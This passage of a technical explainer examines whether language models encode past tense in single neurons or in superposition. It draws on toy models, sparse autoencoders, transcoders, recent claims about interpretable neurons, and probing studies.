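where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature at right angles to all others has D = 1. One of an opposite pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = ½. In the triangle D is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, and in the pentagon it is ⅖. When 400 equally important features shared 30 dimensions, their values clustered at such fractions instead of spreading evenly.

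A feature's D doesn't measure how the feature is spread across neurons. When all the features are orthogonal, each has D = 1, even if none of them lies along a neuron's axis. Computing D also requires knowing the directions of all the other features, so nobody can yet compute it for past tense in a language model.

### The pull towards single neurons

The axes of *h* have no special role in this toy model, because rotating W doesn't change WᵀW and so doesn't change the outputs. The same is true of the residual stream's axes, although the optimiser may still favour some of them.

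The MLP activations do not have this freedom because they have a privileged basis. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45° to (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1), so the result depends on the axes. A neuron with only one feature on it can apply the nonlinearity to that feature alone. This creates an incentive to align features with neurons, which superposition works against.

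To see both forces together, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the compressed layer, so that *h* = ReLU(W*x*). At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five neurons and kept the one with the lowest loss.

| Share of inputs on which a feature is active | Neurons with one feature | Neurons that share features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% or more | 5 | none |
| 20–50% | 3 | 2, for three features |
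| 15% | 2 | 3, for five features |
| 12% | 1 | 4, for six features |
| 5–8% | none | 5, for eight features |
| 4% or less | none | 5, for ten features |

In the last row, each feature has its own pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them. Seeing one neuron fire therefore gives a one-in-four chance of naming the feature, while reading all five can identify it. In this example, superposition causes the gap, which resembles the one between the best neuron and a learned direction.

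The network in this experiment doesn't need its hidden ReLU and avoids using it where possible. A further experiment made the nonlinearity necessary by having 40 neurons compute the absolute values of 100 features, using the identity |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each feature takes two neurons under this identity, so 40 neurons have room for 20 features. With dense features, each neuron served one feature, and with sparse ones the network computed more than 20 absolute values. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to serve no others. Many neurons had a large weight on one feature and small weights on several more, so their strongest activations seemed to reflect a single feature and their weaker ones a mixture.

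Some of these networks also shared neurons unequally between features. If a neuron receives features *a* and *b* with weights 2 and ½, and the network reads them back with weights ½ and 2, the reading of *a* is *a* + *b*/4 and the reading of *b* is 4*a* + *b*. The error on *a* is fairly small, but a second neuron has to suppress the large error on *b*. This lets an important feature share a neuron with little interference.

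Elhage and colleagues expect superposition and the mix of single-feature and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real models, but they are much less sure about the polygons. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* raises a further doubt, because the toy model penalises even tiny positive interference, which real networks presumably ignore. In support, it cites sparse autoencoders that round small values to zero and outperform those that do not.

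### Thousands of dimensions

Interference is much milder in a large space. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use a known lower limit on the largest overlap among *n* unit vectors in *d* dimensions:

largest |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((*n* − *d*) / (*d*(*n* − 1)))

For three vectors in a plane this gives ½, which the triangle achieves. For 100,000 features in Llama's 4,096 dimensions it gives 0.015, so the features can be nearly orthogonal even though they outnumber the dimensions 24 to 1.

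Small overlaps between feature directions add up when many features are active at once. Suppose past tense has strength 1 when present, and about 100 other features with random directions are also active. Their interference on the tense reading has a standard deviation of about √(100/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the tense direction then has a sensitivity of 6.4 and is 99.9% accurate. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, its sensitivity is 2.8 and its accuracy is 92%. The best single neuron is about 57% accurate in both. With a rotated code of orthogonal features, the tense direction would be perfectly accurate in both models, however many other features were active.

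Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove limits on how many active features a network of this kind can identify exactly when each feature is either on or off. For typical random sets of active features, the limit is on the order of *d*/log *n*, where *d* is the number of dimensions and *n* is the number of features. Exact identification of every possible set, including those whose interference adds up, is guaranteed only up to the order of √*d*, even with ideally spaced directions. With 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 features, these expressions equal about 356 and 64, but the actual limits also depend on constant factors.

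Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for superposition in four families of language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the output matrix as the feature's vector. The average squared overlap between rows was roughly proportional to 1/*m*, where *m* is the model's width, and they conclude that the models are in strong superposition. Some overlap was certain, because 50,000 token vectors cannot all be orthogonal in a few thousand dimensions, and random directions would also give an average of 1/*m*. Since the study measured overlap between tokens, it does not show how much the direction for past tense overlaps with others.

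*A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) draws on identifiability theory, which studies when a network must recover the variables that generated its data. The theory implies that networks trained to classify recover these variables up to a linear mixing. If tense is one of the variables, it should have a direction, but that direction need not match a single neuron. Compressed sensing then gives conditions under which the original features can be unmixed if few are active at once. The last step is to test whether people can interpret the unmixed features.

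The mixing result in the preprint *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) depends on strong conditions: every variable must matter for the task, the map from variables to activations must be invertible, and training must reach the best possible solution. The preprint's examples are images. The activations for an elephant plus those for a pink ball roughly equal the activations for a picture with both. The preprint takes its formal definition of superposition from Smolensky, who uses the term for this additivity alone. That definition is weaker than the one used for the toy model, because a layer with fewer features than neurons can satisfy it.

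Overlapping features also affect the connections between layers. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note by Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), treats the entries of WᵀW as the effective weights from each input feature to each output feature. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, many of these are interference weights, which link unrelated features only because their directions overlap. When the researchers trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were large in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complex version, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so discarding small weights did not separate them. If this holds in language models, a list of the words that a tense direction makes more likely could include some unrelated to tense. The researchers stress that their results are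 preliminary and deserve low confidence.

### What the theory predicts for past tense

In the toy models, rare and less important features are the first to share dimensions. Past tense is frequent, since most stories and news reports use it, and important, since a model that didn't represent it would mispredict many verbs. The theory therefore seems to predict that tense gets its own dimension, and perhaps its own neuron in the MLP activations. This is a serious problem for explaining weak past-tense neurons by superposition.

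How serious it is depends on what counts as an occurrence. Suppose tense is active on a share *p* of tokens and competes for one dimension with a much rarer feature that is *r* times as important. By the same calculation as before, sharing is better than dropping the rare feature when

*p*(1 + *r*) < 2*r*

If tense is active on half of all tokens, *r* has to exceed ⅓, but if it is active on one token in 20, *r* only has to exceed about 1/40. Sentence tense could be active through a whole story, while verb marking is active only at verbs. Under the theory, sentence tense could therefore have its own dimension while verb marking shares one with other features.

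Rare features that share a tense neuron would do little to make it a worse indicator of tense. An MLP neuron might respond to past-tense verbs and also to 100 unrelated features, each present on one token in 10,000. The unrelated features would trigger it on only about 1% of tokens, so it would still be a very good indicator of tense, despite being polysemantic and in superposition. A neuron is a poor indicator of a frequent feature only if the feature's direction is spread over many neurons or other frequent features share that neuron.

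One possible defense of superposition is that it predicts a tense neuron only in the MLP activations. In the residual stream, tense could have a full dimension of its own that doesn't line up with any single neuron. That rotation alone would explain why individual neurons there encode tense only weakly, so their weakness isn't evidence for or against superposition.

Another reply relies on a version of the toy model in which frequent features overlap too. Liu and colleagues gave features different frequencies and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, which shrinks weights during training. With weak superposition, the network stored only the most frequent features, without interference. With strong superposition, it stored all of them, and even the frequent ones overlapped slightly. In a network of width *m*, about *m*²/2 features could have overlaps near the minimum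 of 1/√*m*, and the rarer ones overlapped more. For a width of 768, that is nearly 295,000 features, and tense would surely be among them. Tense would then be in superposition, but so would every other feature in the model, so the claim would not distinguish tense from the rest.

A model might also have several past-tense features instead of one, with separate features for regular "-ed" verbs, for "was" and "were", for the past in reported speech, and for verbs like "put", whose tense depends on context. Each would be rarer than past tense as a whole and more likely to share neurons. A probe trained on all past-tense examples would find a direction that combines them. This is the easiest of the replies to test, because a probe's direction should work less well on kinds of past tense that were missing from its training data.

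The toy model also suggests which features tense should overlap with. Elhage and colleagues found that the network tended to store two features in opposite directions if they never occurred together. Features that always occurred together were orthogonal if the network had enough dimensions, and pointed in similar directions if it did not. In one network, two sets of ten such features shared ten dimensions, and the features within each set were orthogonal. A given verb can't be both past and present, so those two features should lie at opposite ends of one axis. Tense and number often occur together at verbs, so they should be nearly orthogonal and overlap mostly with features of other tokens. A study that measures activations only at verbs might therefore find little interference, even in a model with a great deal of superposition.

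### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity in individual neurons, and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition for several other reasons, such as when the network stores features along directions that are rotated relative to the neurons.

One cause of shared neurons is chance at the start of training. The research report *Incidental polysemanticity* uses a toy network with at least as many neurons as features. A penalty during training pushes all weights towards zero with equal force, while the benefit of storing a feature pushes each weight up in proportion to its size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear until one neuron represents the feature, usually the neuron that started with the largest weight for it.

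In a layer of *m* neurons, the probability that two features start out with the same leading neuron is 1/*m*. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* features, so about *n*²/2*m* pairs start out sharing a neuron. With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, that is about 50 pairs. In about half of them, the two weights have opposite signs, so the output ReLU prevents any error and the neuron keeps both features. In the rest, the signs are the same, and interference removes at least one of the features from the neuron. The number of shared neurons becomes negligible only when *m* approaches *n*², so widening a layer is an inefficient way to prevent sharing.

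Each input to these networks contained only one feature. A commenter on the report predicted that shared neurons would become much rarer if features occurred together, and the researchers agreed that this needed testing. The objection is strong for tense, because every past-tense verb also has a meaning, a subject and an aspect. If tense happened to share a neuron with one of these, the network would make more errors, and training would probably separate them. Tense could keep sharing neurons with features that never occur at verbs. The weight penalty is also uncommon in practice, although *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) reports that noise in the neurons can have the same effect.

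*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* presents imperfect training as one of the most likely alternatives to superposition. If two features are independent and each is active on 1% of tokens, they occur together on one token in 10,000. A neuron that fails to distinguish them only in those cases adds very little to the loss, so training may never separate them even when the network has spare neurons.

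Other cases come from how researchers define and count polysemantic neurons. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons that respond to both a financial bank and a river bank. Such a neuron may be responding to the word "bank" before the model has worked out its meaning. The study finds that shared word forms account for most of the overlap that standard measures attribute to superposition, and that only a small remainder is genuine. English verb endings can lead to the same mistake. A neuron that detects only the spelling "-ed" may look polysemantic because it fires on "she walked", "a painted wall" and "it was finished", which a grammarian would put in three categories.

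The number of neurons counted as polysemantic also depends on the selection threshold. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations for each class of text in several datasets, and called a neuron polysemantic if it was selected for more than one class. For positive and negative film reviews, the two selections overlapped by more than 60%. Two random selections of that size would overlap by 30%, and a neuron that is highly active on any English text would be in both. By this definition, a neuron that responds to all verbs would count as polysemantic for past and present tense, even though it does not distinguish between them.

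These causes call for different remedies. If a layer has too few neurons for its features, adding more should help. For chance collisions, *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests copying the shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise and continuing training, in the hope that each copy will keep one of the two features. The paper leaves open whether anyone can tell the two causes apart in a finished model without a record of its training.

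## Inspection studies: what neurons and dictionary features respond to

The most direct way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages where the neuron is most active, and look for what they have in common. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a post on a new nonlinearity for the MLP block, reports that a person using this method could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of the MLP neurons in ordinary models and 60% in models with the new nonlinearity.

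Many other neurons respond to a mixture. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an MLP neuron in a one-layer transformer that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If superposition causes such mixtures, each of the four kinds of text has its own direction, and all four directions have some weight on this neuron, so examining the neuron more closely would not separate them. Researchers would have to find the directions without knowing in advance what the features are or how many exist, usually with sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

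### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary, which it learns during training. The entries of the dictionary are called latents. First, an encoder computes how active each latent is:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(*h* − *b*) + cᵢ)

Here *h* is the activation vector, eᵢ is the list of weights with which latent *i* reads it, and *b* and cᵢ are learned constants. The ReLU turns negative values into 0, so a latent can be completely inactive. A decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active latents:

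*h*′ = *b* + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where dᵢ is the direction of latent *i*, with length 1. Training reduces the sum

|*h* − *h*′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that grows with the total activity of the latents. Some SAEs instead use a top-k rule, which keeps the *k* most active latents and sets the rest to 0.

The dictionary has more latents than the layer has neurons because, under the superposition hypothesis, the layer stores more features than neurons. But such a dictionary can rebuild the same vector in infinitely many ways. For example, three unit vectors A, B and C in a plane, 120° apart, add up to zero, so A also equals 2A + B + C. The penalty is λ for the first version and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first. That is the right choice if few features are active at once.

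Bricken and colleagues chose this simple encoder partly because more powerful algorithms might recover features that the model itself cannot access. Training uses neither labels nor the model's predictions, so nothing directs an SAE towards tense. Researchers have to work out afterwards what each latent responds to, using the same kind of inspection they use for neurons.

### Rating latents and neurons

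Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons of their one-layer model. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096. They left out 460 of its latents that were never or almost never active.

One of the researchers then rated neurons and latents without knowing which was which. Scores depended on how confident and specific an explanation was and whether it fitted both the unit's activations and its effect on the output. Many mixed neurons look coherent in their strongest examples, so the team divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and latents. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median interval of a latent scored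 12.

The team repeated the comparison with Anthropic's language model Claude as the rater. Claude wrote an explanation of each unit from examples and used it to predict the unit's activations on new text, which worked considerably better for latents than for neurons. Claude also used the explanation to judge which tokens the unit would make more likely, and was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The SAE's training did not use the studied model's output, so this result is some evidence that the latents reflect how that model works and not merely patterns in the text.

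One well-documented latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The neuron that correlates most closely with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and the latent's direction has weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 neurons. Arabic script is a good candidate for superposition because it is rare in these data, whereas past tense is far more common.

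In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues made a similar comparison in multilayer models and added two controls. They used random directions to test whether any direction would look interpretable, and principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) to test whether a simple rotation of the axes is enough. The latents generally scored higher than both.

### A latent for past-tense verbs

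Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, lists one labelled "past-tense verbs and their variations in different forms". It belongs to an SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on the residual stream of Pythia-70M after the second of the model's six layers. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the label from example tokens and the latent's activation on them.

The latent's direction does not line up with any single neuron. Its largest weight is 0.19 and the next two are 0.14, while a random direction in this 512-neuron stream would typically have a largest weight of about 0.14. The highest correlation between the latent and any neuron is only 0.19. If the label is accurate, a search through single neurons at this layer would easily miss what the latent detects.

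But the label shows only that past-tense verbs were prominent in the examples GPT-4o-mini received. It doesn't measure the latent's precision (how many of the tokens that activate it are past-tense verbs) or its recall (how many past-tense verbs activate it). The latent is active on 0.438% of tokens, so if past-tense verbs made up 2% of tokens, its recall could be at most 22%, even if it activated on nothing else.

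Precision can also vary with the strength of the activation. For the Arabic latent, it was 25% at the weakest activations and 98% at the strongest, so someone who read only the top examples would have thought the latent nearly perfect. Bricken and colleagues could measure this because Arabic characters have their own range of character codes. Measuring it for tense would require text with grammatical labels. The most useful words for testing whether a latent detects tense or spelling would be past forms without "-ed", such as "went", and words with "-ed" that aren't past-tense verbs, such as "hundred".

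Explanations of neurons also change with the dataset, as Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this finding among the reasons researchers turned away from neurons. The same can happen to latents. In a collection of novels, a latent for storytelling would have past-tense verbs in most of its top examples and could be mistaken for a past-tense latent. Only texts such as histories and police reports would reveal the mistake. Varied text and examples from the whole range of activation reduce this risk, but they do not show what a unit does in the model.

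The tokens that the Pythia latent directly makes most likely are fragments such as "irectory" and "icense", and those it makes least likely include "smelled" and "varied". So even if it detects past-tense verbs, it doesn't directly promote them as the next word. This is unsurprising in an early layer. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) examined the weights of latents in Llama 3.1 8B and found that in the first layers, many read a coherent group of input tokens but almost none promoted a coherent group of output tokens. In late layers, the pattern was reversed.

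Liu and Deng also tested such readings causally. In Llama and in Google's Gemma 2 9B, they chose latents that seemed to promote particular groups of tokens and set each one to zero. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, this changed the score of the expected token more than removing a comparable latent did. A label like "past-tense verbs" needs this kind of check before it can count as a claim about what the model does.

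### Interpretable latents without superposition

High ratings for latents do not show that a layer is in superposition, because an SAE could also recover clean directions from a layer whose features are orthogonal but not aligned with its neurons.

Bricken and colleagues found another way mixed neurons can arise without superposition when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. They explain the result with a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is active only in the first context, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is active in the first two contexts, the model always has to guess between two tokens, which gives a lower loss of ln 2, or 0.69, so training favours the mixed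 neuron.

Latents can look interpretable even when the model has learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect results in which SAEs, probes and other methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. This may be because a random network's activations still carry the identity of the input token, and so preserve structure in the text.

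To test for this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their trained model and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the researchers could make little sense of the others. Training therefore does add structure, but the control also shows that a latent that responds to a list of "-ed" words could come largely from the tokens themselves. A latent that distinguished the past "put" from the present "put" would be much better evidence that the model had computed the tense.

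### Splitting and absorption

The size of a dictionary also affects which latents appear in it. In one of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries, more than a hundred latents responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. An SAE could likewise split past tense into separate latents for verbs of speech, verbs of motion and verbs in legal documents. The number of latents therefore does not measure how many features the model has.

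A related problem is absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive on inputs that a narrower latent covers. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation at "was" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for past tense and one for the verb "be". Two latents, each with strength 1, can reconstruct it at a penalty of 2λ. A single latent for "was", pointing along the diagonal, reconstructs the same vector with strength √2, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favors leaving the past-tense latent inactive at "was", even though the past-tense direction is fully present there.

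Something similar may explain gaps in the Arabic latent. In a random sample, it failed to respond to five instances of the prefix "al-", and a different latent for Arabic script was active at exactly those places. A tense latent could therefore have poor recall even in a layer where a weighted sum of the neurons predicts tense almost perfectly. Splitting and absorption make single latents unreliable detectors, but a probe trained on latents can add several of them together.

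### Transcoder latents that match single neurons

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, as a sum of a few directions. Because it replaces the whole block, researchers use transcoders to trace circuits without interpreting the MLP neurons. If each of those neurons responded to a mix of many unrelated features, transcoder latents should rarely resemble them.

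Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder latents closely match single neurons. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. An MLP neuron in these models multiplies two readings of the residual stream, so its output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and different inputs produce each sign. They therefore treated each sign as a separate unit. They called a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding weights of one neuron. Random directions in thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0.

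In the late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features made up from 6% of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37% in the largest. They accounted for 58% to 83% of all latent activations. They were far less common in early layers.

Latents other than neuron features were less reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with 256,000 latents each from different random starts, about 20,400 latents in one had a close match in the other, and 12,600 of those were neuron features. The remaining latents often stayed near their random starting directions in top-k transcoders, but most of the active ones moved well away in a transcoder with a different sparsity rule. Neuron features accounted for nearly all of the agreement between the transcoder and the MLP block on how small changes in the input affect the output.

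Transcoders did better than neurons on rare, specific patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The chosen transcoder latent was active on the right phrase in its strongest example for 76% of the phrases. The chosen neuron almost never was. The neurons still ranked examples with the phrase above examples without it about 99% of the time. Similarly, a neuron could separate past from present very well on a test set even if its strongest activations have nothing to do with tense.

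Neuron features were on average more than ten times as frequent as other latents. This fits the toy models' prediction that common features are the most likely to get their own neuron, and it makes past tense a plausible candidate for a dedicated neuron in the later MLP layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test tense, and their results do not apply to SAEs on the residual stream, such as the one containing the Pythia latent.

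### Reading neurons directly

Findings like these have revived interest in the neurons themselves. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) notes that a researcher can read a neuron without training a second model, remove it to test what it does, and read it again at another stage of training. Older studies lost much of this benefit because they did not state a threshold for listing neurons and their readings did not carry over to other studies.

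*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues that most polysemantic neurons have a single job that researchers failed to recognise. Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, who wrote the paper, had earlier helped to establish the idea of superposition. In this account, a neuron acquires related meanings as it grows during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of an MLP neuron) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs.

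In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that this figure was for GPT-2 XL, and that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons from the same model. The change of model therefore explains only part of the rise, and the rest must come from better tools or a more lenient criterion.

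| MLP neurons examined | Criterion | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary models in the SoLU experiment | A person quickly finds a clear hypothesis | 35% |
| One-layer transformer, Bricken and colleagues | Blind rating over the whole range of activation | Median of 0 out of 14 |
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | The most generous measure of an automated method | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | One main meaning | About 70% |
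| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | One main job for each pole | About 90% |

thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, a review of the reactions, points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

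Much of the disagreement is about weak activations. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines, and acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many such cases count. Shabalin and Piotrowski's automated test also gave results that depended on weak activations. Neurons were about as coherent as transcoder latents at their strongest activations, but noticeably less coherent over the whole range. Weak activations probably explain part of the gap between Cammarata's 90% and the median score of 0 in the one-layer model.

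Weak activations matter less if the model hardly uses them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. That loss is an average over all tokens, so it could still hide a larger effect on tense, which directly affects only some tokens.

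Tigges and colleagues also gave written descriptions of neurons to a judge model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a given passage. The comparison passages were random text, so this is an easy test for a grammatical feature. The description "verbs" might pass it even for a neuron that responds only to past-tense verbs. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

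Shone and Dunlap examine how neurons affect the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" when the prompt is about a program that cracks passwords (John the Ripper) and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, but the neuron contributes the same thing to the output. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Similarly, a neuron that is active after "Yesterday she" and after "In ancient Rome, people" could look polysemantic to someone who reads its inputs, even though it raises the probability of past-tense verbs in both places.

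Even if Cammarata is right about most neurons, there may be no single neuron that encodes past tense. A layer could instead have separate neurons for "said", "was", storytelling and historical dates. Each would be easy to describe, but they would reliably indicate tense only in combination.

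## Probing studies: reading grammar from one neuron, a few neurons or all of them

Probing studies can measure how well combinations of neurons indicate tense. A researcher trains probes on verbs labelled past or present and varies the number of neurons each probe can use. Tense information is concentrated if a probe using one neuron scores almost as well as one using the whole layer, and spread out if the score keeps rising over dozens or hundreds of neurons.

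### Choosing the neurons

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most *k* non-zero weights. For *k* = 1, a researcher can try every neuron. A layer of 768 neurons has 294,528 pairs and more than 10²² sets of ten, so trying every set soon becomes impossible as *k* grows, and most studies use a shortcut.

The cheapest is the class-mean difference, which gives neuron *i* the score

sᵢ = |average of neuron *i* on past verbs − average on present verbs|

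and keeps the *k* neurons with the highest scores. This is the numerator of the neuron's sensitivity, without the division by its noise, so it favours neurons with a wide range of values even if they are noisy. It also scores each neuron separately. It can select two neurons that carry the same information and leave out one that would help by cancelling another's noise.

Another method trains a probe on all the neurons and adds an L1 penalty, λ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), to its loss. The penalty pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, and the researcher keeps the neurons with the largest remaining weights. This method takes overlap between neurons into account, but the choice of penalty affects how distributed a concept looks. Suppose two neurons always have identical values, and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty is the same for the weights (1, 0) and (½, ½). A penalty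 on squared weights is 1 for the first pair and ½ for the second, so it leads the probe to use both neurons, even though the model is the same.

Exact search looks for the best set of *k* neurons and proves that no other set has a lower loss. It rules out large groups of sets at once, but is still feasible only for small *k*.

### Ranking neurons in earlier models

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained probes to predict grammatical tags from the neurons of translation models and language models built from LSTMs, a recurrent design older than the transformer. They penalized both the absolute and squared values of the probes' weights, and ranked neurons by the size of their weights in the probe. They then retrained each probe on only the top or bottom tenth of the ranking, which was 200 of 2,000 neurons in the translation models.

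| Tags and model | Most frequent tag of each word | All neurons | Top 10% | Bottom 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English parts of speech, translation | 91.6% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 80.6% |
| French morphology, translation | 89.5% | 88.0% | 73.5% | 65.8% |
| German morphology, translation | 83.7% | 87.3% | 79.3% | 75.4% |
| French morphology, language model | 89.5% | 90.1% | 79.5% | 61.6% |
| German morphology, language model | 83.7% | 86.5% | 78.3% | 66.1% |

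The morphological tags combine tense with properties such as person and number, so these scores don't measure tense alone. On morphology, a probe using 200 neurons scores 8 to 14.5 points lower than a probe using all neurons, and the lowest-ranked neurons still contain considerable information.

For individual tags, Dalvi and colleagues counted how many neurons, starting with those weighted most heavily, made up a quarter of a probe's total absolute weight. Verb tags, including the French simple past, took several dozen neurons, while the names of months took only a couple. If the weights followed a bell curve, the top 190 or so of the 2,000 neurons would make up a quarter of the total, so the weights for the simple past are more concentrated than that. Part of the concentration may come from the L1 penalty.

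They also found a neuron in the English translation model with strongly positive values on third-person present verbs, such as "supports", and strongly negative values on past ones. Their example of a past verb is "misappropriated" in "funds misappropriated under the Qadhafi regime". This is a passive participle, not a past-tense verb, so the neuron may track the word's form instead of its tense.

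*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) examines how few neurons are enough to identify a grammatical attribute. The study covered attributes in 36 languages, using the final layer of multilingual BERT, whose 768 outputs are residual-stream coordinates. The method started with the best neuron and repeatedly added whichever one helped most, up to 50. Doing this with an ordinary probe would require training about 38,400 classifiers for each attribute.

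They avoided that by fitting a multivariate bell curve to the activations for each value of an attribute, such as past and present. The curve for any subset of neurons consists of the matching entries of the full mean and covariance matrix, so it needs no retraining. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a word is past:

P(past | *h*) = P(*h* | past)P(past) / [P(*h* | past)P(past) + P(*h* | present)P(present)]

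For English tense, the two best neurons largely separated past from present, with some overlap. Averaged over all attributes and languages, about 35 neurons held most of the information that the method could extract, and using all 768 neurons instead of 50 added little or no accuracy. If each attribute were encoded along a random direction, with the sensitivity of 4 assumed earlier, using only 50 neurons would lower accuracy by several points. The attributes therefore seem to be concentrated in fewer neurons than they would be if their directions were random.

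However, the full-vector score is a weak basis for comparison, because a bell curve over 768 neurons has 296,064 parameters and the English training data contained only 8,129 present-tense and 9,359 past-tense words. A probe with fewer parameters might have gained more from the remaining neurons.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues ran the same test on fastText, an older method that gives each word form one fixed vector, whatever the context. It needed only about 10 of its 300 neurons (the entries in the vector), or 3%, compared with 35 for BERT, or 5%. Its two best neurons also separated English past from present more clearly than BERT's did. FastText has the same vector for "put" in the present and in the past, so a good tense score from two neurons doesn't require a model that works out tense from context.

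### Probes that recognise words

The scores in the first column of the table above suggest the same problem. They come from a lookup that gives each word its most frequent tag and ignores the sentence. For French morphology, the lookup beat the full probe on the translation model, and for English parts of speech it came within two points of it. A probe could match most of these scores by recognising individual words.

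Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether probes memorise words by giving each word a random control label, the method that Li and Subramani later used for inflection. The bell-curve probe memorised the control labels much better than a linear probe did. It was also usually more accurate on real grammatical labels, especially with few neurons, so some of its advantage probably comes from memorising words.

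Control labels measure only how easily a probe can memorise. Testing the probe on verbs absent from its training data shows more directly what it has learned about tense. The table shows how probes trained on regular verbs should perform, depending on which cue they rely on.

| Test verbs | Memorised words | The ending "-ed" | Usual tense of each word form | Tense in context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
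| Training verbs in new sentences | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| New regular verbs: "they jumped", "they jump" | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| New irregular verbs: "they sang", "they sing" | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Unchanging verbs: "they put" in both tenses | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

The subject should be "they", because the "-s" in "sings" would reveal the present tense. Conneau and colleagues used different verbs for training and testing, which rules out the first cue but not the "-ed" ending.

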